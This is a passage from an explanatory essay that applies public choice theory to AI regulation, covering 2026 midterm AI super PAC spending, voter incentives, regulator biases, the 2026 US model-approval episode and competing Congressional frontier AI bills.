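A lobby that loses can come back with another bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes such an attempt the following June. In late November 2026 the privacy group EPIC was still fighting federal efforts to override state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The ability to keep trying is part of the advantage Olson described, because a company's lobbyists stay on the payroll between votes, while a loose coalition must reassemble each time.

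### AI super PACs in the 2026 midterms

AI companies and their investors also tried to influence who sits in Congress, mainly through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Leading the Future, a network launched in August 2025, supports light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave the network $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its biggest donors.

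A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to an associated nonprofit, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic barred its money from being spent on elections, but that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million.

The two networks fought hardest over a Democratic primary in New York in June 2026. Alex Bores, one of the candidates, had co-written the state's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost despite the larger spending on his side, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and was not an opponent of regulation. Leading the Future's spending may still help its cause if it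 makes other legislators wary of writing AI bills.

Published totals for the whole election differ widely, mostly because they cover different things. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) puts the spending in the "hundreds of millions", while *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) counts $29 million. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) and the *Money flow* page of White's Citation Needed tracker give two other figures.

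| Sum | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $29 million | Spending on candidates by groups on the industry's side only, shortly before the election | Rouhandeh |
| $50.7 million | Both networks, primaries only | Sledge |
| $79 million | All AI super PACs, in 68 House and Senate races | Stan |
| $250 million | Cryptocurrency and AI super PACs together | White |
| $387 million | Everything that crypto and AI companies and their associates had put in by June, spent or not | Citation Needed |

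Crypto accounts for $170 million of the $250 million, which leaves about $80 million for AI and agrees with the $79 million. That is the best figure for AI spending on the congressional elections. It excludes any spending by nonprofits that don't have to report it, as well as spending on state races, which *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) covers. The sum is small for an industry with billions at stake, which is consistent with the Tullock paradox.

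In November, the AI industry's preferred candidate lost the competitive race on which it had spent the most. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

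The national swing makes the effect of AI groups' spending hard to judge. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress, and Gioino (2026) reports in *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics’* that candidates backed by billionaires with other interests also lost. Pro-industry AI groups had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats. Republicans with AI money might, for example, have done 7 points worse than in the previous election, while Republicans in similar seats without it did 8 points worse. The money would then have gained its recipients a point, but a count of defeats would not show this if they all lost.

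Public First's candidates make the count still harder to interpret. Most of the Republicans backed by either network lost, so a defeat for "AI money" could be a defeat for the side that wants more regulation. Crypto spending causes a similar problem. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the two industries' side lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called, with $74.7 million spent on the losing side. But the crypto industry had spent $64 million on the Ohio Senate race alone.

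A group's win rate can also overstate its influence on elections. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, where its candidates would have won anyway. The crypto network Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92 per cent, but it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Money spent on a safe seat is more likely to buy a future legislator's goodwill than to change the result. If it does buy goodwill, the effects will appear in votes on preemption in the new Congress.

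### Rational ignorance and the anger over data centres

Voters can defeat an organised interest without raising money if they know enough to vote against it. Anthony Downs argued in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) that they have little reason to learn that much. If the better candidate's victory would be worth $10,000 to a voter, and her chance of deciding the election is one in ten million, her vote is worth a tenth of a cent to her. If studying AI policy made her 10 percentage points more likely to pick the better candidate, the study would be worth a hundredth of a cent. Economists use the term "rational ignorance" for a voter's decision not to study an issue because the expected benefit is so small.

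The result assumes that the voter counts only her own gain. If the better candidate were worth $100 to each of 300 million people, the total would be $30 billion, and a one-in-ten-million chance of securing it would be worth $3,000 to someone who cared about all of them equally. Studying would then be worth $300. Many people do vote with others in mind, so Downs's argument works best as a claim about how much effort voters will make. It allows for people who study politics out of duty or interest.

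Voters had clear opinions about AI in 2026. Rouhandeh cites a CNN poll in which more than 75 per cent had fears or concerns about its growth, and reports that seven in ten Americans oppose data centres near them. On election day voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. These results fit Downs's theory fairly well, though they appear to contradict it, because residents learn about a data centre by living near it and paying their electricity bills, which takes almost no extra effort. Olson's theory fits too, because neighbours are a smaller group than the national public and each has more to lose.

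By contrast, voters have no everyday experience of the danger that an AI model might help someone make a biological weapon, and they need technical knowledge to judge a proposed safety test. A voter can be afraid of AI without knowing whether a candidate supports independent testing of models. Politicians can then satisfy her by opposing a data centre, which may do nothing about the most dangerous models. The evidence against Downs would be better if it showed that voters knew the candidates' positions on frontier AI and changed their votes because of them. The New York primary couldn't provide such evidence, because both leading candidates campaigned on AI safety.

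### Short-termism and future generations

Even well-informed voters may not reward prevention. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), by Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in American counties. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness, even though the paper estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. A president who moved money from relief to preparedness would therefore reduce future damage but probably lose votes.

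Rational ignorance helps to explain this, because voters notice a relief cheque more easily than a flood that did not happen. They may also fail to notice the accidents that AI rules prevent. The comparison is imperfect, since floods recur and governments have long experience of them, while an AI catastrophe would have no close precedent. Governments can also make companies pay for AI safety, which costs taxpayers less than a flood barrier.

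People not yet born can't vote. If a rule would cost today's voters $3 billion and save people in the next century $30 billion, those future people can't reward anyone for passing it. They also can't buy anything from today's AI companies, so markets underserve them for much the same reason. This is an argument against government regulation only if companies or private regulators would represent future people better.

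Concern for future people may not be needed to justify action, however. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023) that the interests of people now alive would justify much more spending on prevention. For example, cutting the chance that everyone dies by a tenth of a percentage point would save 340,000 American lives on average. At $10 million a life, close to what US agencies assume, that is worth $3.4 trillion, even ignoring foreigners and future generations. But voters may not reward officials for reducing such risks.

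Caution can also harm people alive today. In the discussion of *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, Matthew Barnett pointed out that about 0.7 per cent of people die each year. If advanced AI would have saved them, a one-year pause would have to cut the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.7 percentage points to benefit people now alive. Daniel Kokotajlo thought that a well-timed pause would cut the risk by at least ten points, while Barnett doubted that pauses help much. They disagreed about how well a pause would work, and neither had to appeal to future generations.

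### Tabarrok's argument against AI regulation

Maxwell Tabarrok's essay combines short-termism with the power of organised groups. It fills in the general three-premise case against regulation as follows:

1. Governments neglect harm that falls abroad or after the next election, as they have with public debt and climate change, so they will neglect the danger of an AI catastrophe too.
2. Governments want AI for war, policing and propaganda, and will develop it whatever rules they impose on companies.
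3. Meanwhile they will use regulation to protect small, organised groups.
4. Even a successful campaign for safety rules can end up serving other purposes, as the environmental movement's did.

Therefore more government involvement would probably increase the worst dangers and reduce the benefits of AI.

The first premise plausibly describes electoral incentives, but the neglect is not complete. In April 2024, the month Tabarrok published the essay, the US commerce secretary named Paul Christiano, a researcher known for his work on AI catastrophe, head of AI safety at the government's AI Safety Institute. The next administration removed "safety" from the institute's name, so officials' attention to the danger may not last.

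The second premise is not a reason to leave companies unregulated, since governments can pursue military AI whether or not they regulate companies. Military projects also draw on commercial research, so rules that slow the companies may slow the armed forces too. Tabarrok would reply that the military would still advance relative to everyone else. That is a reason to limit military AI as well, which only governments can do.

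The essay cites a 2023 Senate hearing on AI as evidence for its third premise. At the hearing, Amy Klobuchar asked about royalties for local news and Marsha Blackburn asked about royalties for the singer Garth Brooks. The lobbying over the AI Act is further evidence that organised groups shape AI rules. But the companies in that case wanted less regulation, so refusing to regulate would have given them most of what they asked for.

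A commenter objected that companies can be short-sighted too, and Tabarrok answered that the price of an asset reflects its future earnings. But shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. If a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1 per cent chance of causing $50 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $500 billion, but the shareholders' expected loss is at most $10 billion. The share price would therefore reflect no more than a fiftieth of the expected damage. The commenter also argued that Tabarrok's picture of politicians "proves too much", because if politicians followed only self-interest, they would obey the highest bidder once elected and democracy would be pointless.

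Kokotajlo accepted more of the fourth premise than most supporters of regulation do. He told Richard Ngo that he had considered regulatory capture the most likely outcome, and he feared a "selective pause" that exempted the largest companies. At a minimum, he proposed that developers tell the public what their internal systems can do and why they expect those systems to behave as intended. He also thought a complete pause would be harder to capture than a more nuanced rule. Meta's 134 pages of suggested changes to the AI Act give this view some support, since a detailed law gives lobbyists many more places to insert an exemption.

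## The incentives of AI regulators and ways to constrain them

The officials who run an AI agency would have interests different from those of the groups that lobby them. The interests that public choice theorists have studied most are the wish for larger budgets and the fear of blame.

### Niskanen's budget-maximising bureau

William Niskanen, an economist who had worked in the US Defense Department, argued in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) that the head of a government bureau seeks the largest possible budget, because pay, staff and reputation tend to grow with it. The bureau is usually the only supplier of its service and knows the costs better than anyone else. So it offers legislators a whole programme for a total budget, which they can take or leave, instead of quoting a price per unit.

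Suppose an agency reviews AI models before release. *Q* reviews are worth 10*Q* − *Q*² to the legislature and cost 6*Q*.

| Reviews | Value | Cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| 3 | 21 | 18 | 3 |
| 4 | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| 5 | 25 | 30 | −5 |

The efficient number of reviews is 2, since a third would add 5 in value and cost 6. The agency offers 4, the largest programme that legislators have no reason to reject. It does each review as cheaply as possible, but the last two cost 12 and are worth only 8, and this loss of 4 cancels the whole surplus from the first two.

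Legislators who know the cost can refuse this offer and demand two reviews for 12. Barry Weingast and Mark Moran argued in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (1983) that the US Federal Trade Commission had followed the wishes of the senators who oversaw it in the 1970s, even though it seemed to be outside congressional control. Legislators may find an AI agency harder to check, because few of them can judge what a proper model test costs.

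Niskanen later revised his theory, arguing that officials maximise the discretionary budget, which is the money left over after they have produced what they promised at the lowest possible cost. In the example, the agency would then offer 2 reviews for 16 and spend the extra 4 on staff or favoured projects. The legislature would get the right number of reviews but still gain nothing.

In *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991), Patrick Dunleavy rejected the assumption that officials try to maximise their budgets. He argued that senior officials gain little personally from a bigger budget and would rather do interesting policy work in a small unit close to power. They therefore reshape their agencies, partly by passing routine work to other organisations, which he called "bureau-shaping". On this view, the heads of an AI agency would write strategy and leave the testing to contractors.

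The US export-control bureau, which polices sales of advanced AI chips, does not fit Niskanen's original theory well. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, complained that its budget was about $200 million, which she compared to the price of a few fighter jets. Its officials may well have wanted more, but Congress did not provide it. An AI agency could likewise do fewer reviews than would be best.

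### Asymmetric errors and the "FDA for AI"

Some supporters of licensing want an "FDA for AI", modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a new drug before anyone can sell it. If such a regulator approves a harmful product, the victims are easy to find and Congress holds hearings. If it delays a good one, the people who would have benefited often never learn of their loss. Officials who want to avoid blame will therefore delay too much.

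Suppose a harmful model does society 90 units of harm and a good one brings 10 units of benefit. If the chance of harm is *p*, society gains from approval when 10(1 − *p*) is greater than 90*p*, or when *p* is below 10 per cent. A regulator who gives harm five times as much weight compares 10(1 − *p*) with 450*p* and approves only models with a risk below about 2 per cent. Of 100 models that each carry a 5 per cent risk, about 95 would be good and bring 950 units of benefit, while the other 5 would do 450 units of harm. The regulator would reject them all, and society would lose a net benefit of 500 units.

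Sam Peltzman looked for this effect in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused birth defects in thousands of children abroad, Congress required drug makers to prove that new drugs worked. The number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year to about 16. Peltzman concluded that patients lost more from missing drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones, and estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on drug purchases.

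Critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and that a simple count gives a minor variant the same weight as a breakthrough. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which had not adopted the American rules. During the 1960s, new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. Regulation therefore seems to explain part of the American decline, though less than a before-and-after comparison suggests.

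The people harmed by regulatory delay are sometimes visible. In 1988 AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster approvals, and the agency later sped up its reviews of drugs for deadly diseases. The owner of a finished AI model can also complain at once about a delay, and its customers know what they are missing. The analogy with unseen victims of slow drug approval fits better for models that companies never build because they expect a refusal.

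The bias can reverse when the possible harm is a catastrophe. Suppose a harmful model would cost society 9,000 instead of 90. Officials should then approve a model only if its chance of causing harm is below about 0.1 per cent. But the blame they fear may not grow with the harm, because they can lose their jobs only once and may discount harm to foreigners or people not yet born. If that blame stays at 450, they will approve models with up to about a 2 per cent chance of harm, some twenty times the right level. The same officials could thus be too strict about chatbots that give bad medical advice and too lax about models that could help start a pandemic.

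Competition between countries pushes in the same direction. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that American limits on model releases could let Chinese rivals win. If officials fear being blamed for that enough to weigh a good model's benefits tenfold, while still weighing a bad model's harm of 90 fivefold, they will approve models with up to an 18 per cent chance of harm, well above the 10 per cent that is best for society. Nobody has measured these weights for AI officials, so the theory can't yet predict whether a real agency would be too cautious or too permissive.

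### International AI agencies

Proposals for international control of AI usually follow one of two models. The first is an agency that would check other people's AI projects, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites. The second is a laboratory that would do research for its member states, like CERN, the European particle physics centre.

Roland Vaubel and Bruno Frey applied public choice theory to international organisations in the 1980s. An international organisation's staff answer to a director, the director to national delegates, the delegates to ministers, the ministers to a legislature, and the legislature to voters. If each of these five links preserved 80 per cent of the voters' control, voters would keep 33 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for a national agency two links away. Monitoring is also weak because of the collective action problem Olson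 described. If 100 governments share an agency's costs equally, an audit that costs one of them $1 million and saves the agency $20 million returns only $200,000 to the government that paid for it.

Vaubel expected such organisations to grow too large and to expand their tasks. He found that the International Monetary Fund lent more in the run-up to the reviews that set its resources. But inspectors have no loans to hand out, and the IAEA's history suggests a different danger, since governments that fear inspection have good reason to keep inspectors weak. The agency's members allowed its regular budget almost no real growth from the mid-1980s until 2003. Before the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme, partly because they visited only the sites that Iraq had declared. An AI agency that inspected only declared data centres could miss undeclared ones in the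 same way.

Vaubel's worries apply better to joint research, where outsiders can't easily tell what a result should cost and each member wants contracts for its own firms. The partners in ITER, an international fusion reactor, agreed in 2006 to aim for a first test in 2016, but their 2024 plan put the start of research in 2034. CERN is a counterexample, since it completed the Large Hadron Collider only about three years late. However, CERN's discoveries have little immediate military or commercial value, so its members can publish them, whereas members of a joint AI laboratory would fight over access to its models.

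An organisation that both built frontier models and inspected other developers' models would be judging its own competitors, which is a reason to give the two tasks to separate organisations. This is reasoning by analogy, because no international body has yet built or inspected frontier models.

### The US approval system of 2026

The United States provided a better test of official discretion in 2026. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" for government review of frontier models. The order stated that it authorised no mandatory licensing, and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* interpreted this as ruling out an FDA for AI. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them until 1 July.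 At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners on 26 June, and by 8 July the administration had cleared a broad launch.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, concludes that the framework is voluntary "in name only" because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches much the same conclusion.

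Officials had few written rules to follow. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the action against Anthropic apparently followed a report from Amazon about a way around a model's safeguards, and that there were no formal tests or agreed thresholds. An essay in the Harvard Law Review argues that export law is a strained basis for the action. The administration had rescinded the rule that would have created a control category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Just Security expected courts to block any permit system without a basis in statute, but courts can act only if somebody sues, and OpenAI complied instead.

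The administration reportedly finished the framework in August but did not publish it. Outsiders do not know which models it covers, who has access to it or whether developers may still share models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*, Lawfare). Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, has sued to obtain information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

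Such secrecy creates opportunities for what Fred McChesney called rent extraction, in which politicians threaten a company with losses and gain from its efforts to avoid them. Anthropic's models were off the market for 19 days. A developer earning $50 million a day from a model would lose $950 million in that time, so it would have reason to spend heavily to win officials' goodwill. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving one political party's committee early access to a model but not the other's, or holding back one company's model while a competitor in which the president's family had invested released its own.

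These abuses are hypothetical. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which makes its motives suspect, but the Center for American Progress accepts that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) asked at the time whether officials were merely punishing one company, and OpenAI's treatment also counts against that idea. Because officials published neither their tests nor their reasons, outsiders can't tell whether a delay was justified or political.

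The episode also changes the comparison that sceptics need to make, because for the most capable models the realistic alternative to a licensing statute may be licensing without a statute. The free-market James Madison Institute warned that a regulatory choke point would become a tool of political power, and preferred voluntary testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office. But in 2026 a nominally voluntary system became a choke point without any new law. By late June some people in the industry were longing for Biden-style rules, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

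### Private certifiers and insulated agencies

Dean Ball and the political economist Steven Callander both assume that organised groups shape regulation to serve their own purposes, but they recommend opposite remedies because they fear different groups.

Ball fears that professions threatened by AI will push regulators to act against it. His essay for Hyperdimensional argues that legislators who want an agency to investigate AI tutors can threaten its budget or reward it with staff and new powers. Under the version of SB 1047 he was discussing, the agency could also have lowered the compute threshold for modified models at will, which would have let it regulate products for schools or law firms. In his view, a single agency therefore gives every profession with political influence one place to apply pressure. He proposes private certifiers instead, which would compete on cost, technical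 standards and methods of checking compliance, and a teachers' union would have to win over all of them.

The weakness of Ball's proposal is that developers can shop around too. If a strict certifier costs a developer $20 million a year and a lenient one $5 million, and both provide the same protection from lawsuits, the developer saves $15 million a year by choosing the lenient one. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but they depend on the officials who oversee the certifiers, and those officials face the political pressures he wants to escape.

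Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a partial remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random half of the factories in the study, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. False reports of compliance fell by 80 per cent, and the factories polluted less. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that six companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. This current White House arrangement does not include random assignment of auditors or payment from a central fund.

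In *Regulating AI*, Callander (2025) fears that by the time officials know which rule is best, the AI industry may be too powerful for them to adopt it. Governments learn what a technology does largely by letting people use it, but as use grows, so do the industry's money, workforce and public support.

| Year | Chance that government knows the right rule | Chance that it can still adopt it | Chance of both, if independent |
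|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| 3 | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| 6 | 90% | 20% | 18% |

Callander's main solution is to create an agency early and protect it from political pressure, for example by requiring a legislative supermajority to overrule it. If that kept the chance of adoption at 60 per cent in year 6, the chance of success would rise from 18 to 54 per cent. He also suggests giving one agency clear authority, so that companies can't seek out a friendlier one, and separating the richest parts of the industry from those with the most jobs and public sympathy.

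Callander admits that the industry might capture the agency. If it did, insulation would protect the agency from reform. Insulation may also fail when the agency needs it. Callander cites the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau as an agency that should have existed before the financial crisis. Congress insulated it with funding outside the annual budget and a director whom the president could not easily dismiss. But the Supreme Court struck down the director's protection in 2020, and in 2025 the Trump administration ordered the bureau's staff to stop most of their work.

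A reader of Ball's essay made a simpler case for acting early. If no agency exists when a scandal breaks, politicians will write a new law in a panic, and it will probably be broader than a modest law passed now. The reader shared Ball's view of officials but still preferred minimal regulation to waiting.

The regulatory markets that Hadfield and Clark propose lie between the two designs. Government would set the outcomes, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and private regulators would compete to achieve them, but AI companies could not opt out. Officials could withdraw the licence of a regulator whose clients caused too much harm. Withdrawing licences works best when harm is frequent and measurable. A private regulator that raised the yearly risk of a catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 per cent would probably have a clean record for decades, so officials would have to judge its methods, and its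 clients could lobby officials about those methods too.

Sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, limit the damage from a bad rule. They also let companies get rid of a rule they dislike by blocking its renewal, without having to win a repeal. Sunset clauses therefore work better for a licensing requirement that protects established companies, which would have to fight in public to keep it, than for a safety duty that the whole industry wants to escape.

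### The proposals before Congress

Members of Congress had proposed three main plans for a frontier AI regulator by early December 2026, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
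| Rule on release | No binding federal safety standards, but government can block a dangerous model | Government must approve each advanced model | Models must meet government standards, and government can block them |

The default rule for releasing models matters most if Congress underfunds the regulator. If ten models are ready and officials have time to examine only four, the MONITOR Act would make the other six wait, while the FRONTIER Act would let companies release them unless officials found a reason to step in. The MONITOR Act therefore carries a greater risk of FDA-style delay, and the FRONTIER Act a greater risk that companies release a dangerous model.

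The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes several provisions of the July 2026 FRONTIER Act that answer public choice objections. Officials could raise the compute and spending thresholds but not lower them, so they could not gradually extend their reach to small companies, as Ball feared they would. Verifiers had to weigh a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk, which should reduce the bias towards refusal. An emergency order would expire after 45 or 90 days, a final order could continue only on a new finding of danger, and the developer could go to court. No federal official could restrict a model for imminent catastrophic risk in any other way, which would have ruled out a repeat of the June action on those grounds.

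The bill's weak point was the market for verifiers. Only the largest developers had to hire one, and *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that there are roughly five such developers. A verifier with two clients would lose half its income by offending one of them. The bill called for a yearly report on verifiers' independence but, unlike the Gujarat experiment, left developers to hire their own verifiers.

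The SAFE AI Act avoids this problem by using government evaluators. It also gives officials the most discretion of the three plans, including the power to limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow. In its favour, it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so victims could seek compensation even if the regulator had been too lenient. One of its sponsors calls it a "floor – not a ceiling" for state laws (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). None of the three plans would override stronger state laws, so a captured federal regulator could not stop California or New York from going further.

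Companies are already trying to shape AI legislation. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, describes a draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers in October. He judges the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and says it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. David Sacks has made the opposite accusation, that Anthropic wants rules too demanding for its rivals.

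All three plans would also put the regulator in the Commerce Department, which exists largely to promote American business. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress split it up in 1974 after critics complained that promotion had compromised safety. An AI regulator in the Commerce Department would be especially exposed to the argument that delays help China.

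Timing is a further difficulty for the SAFE AI Act. The commerce secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting models would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months. Companies could use that time to lobby over the details.
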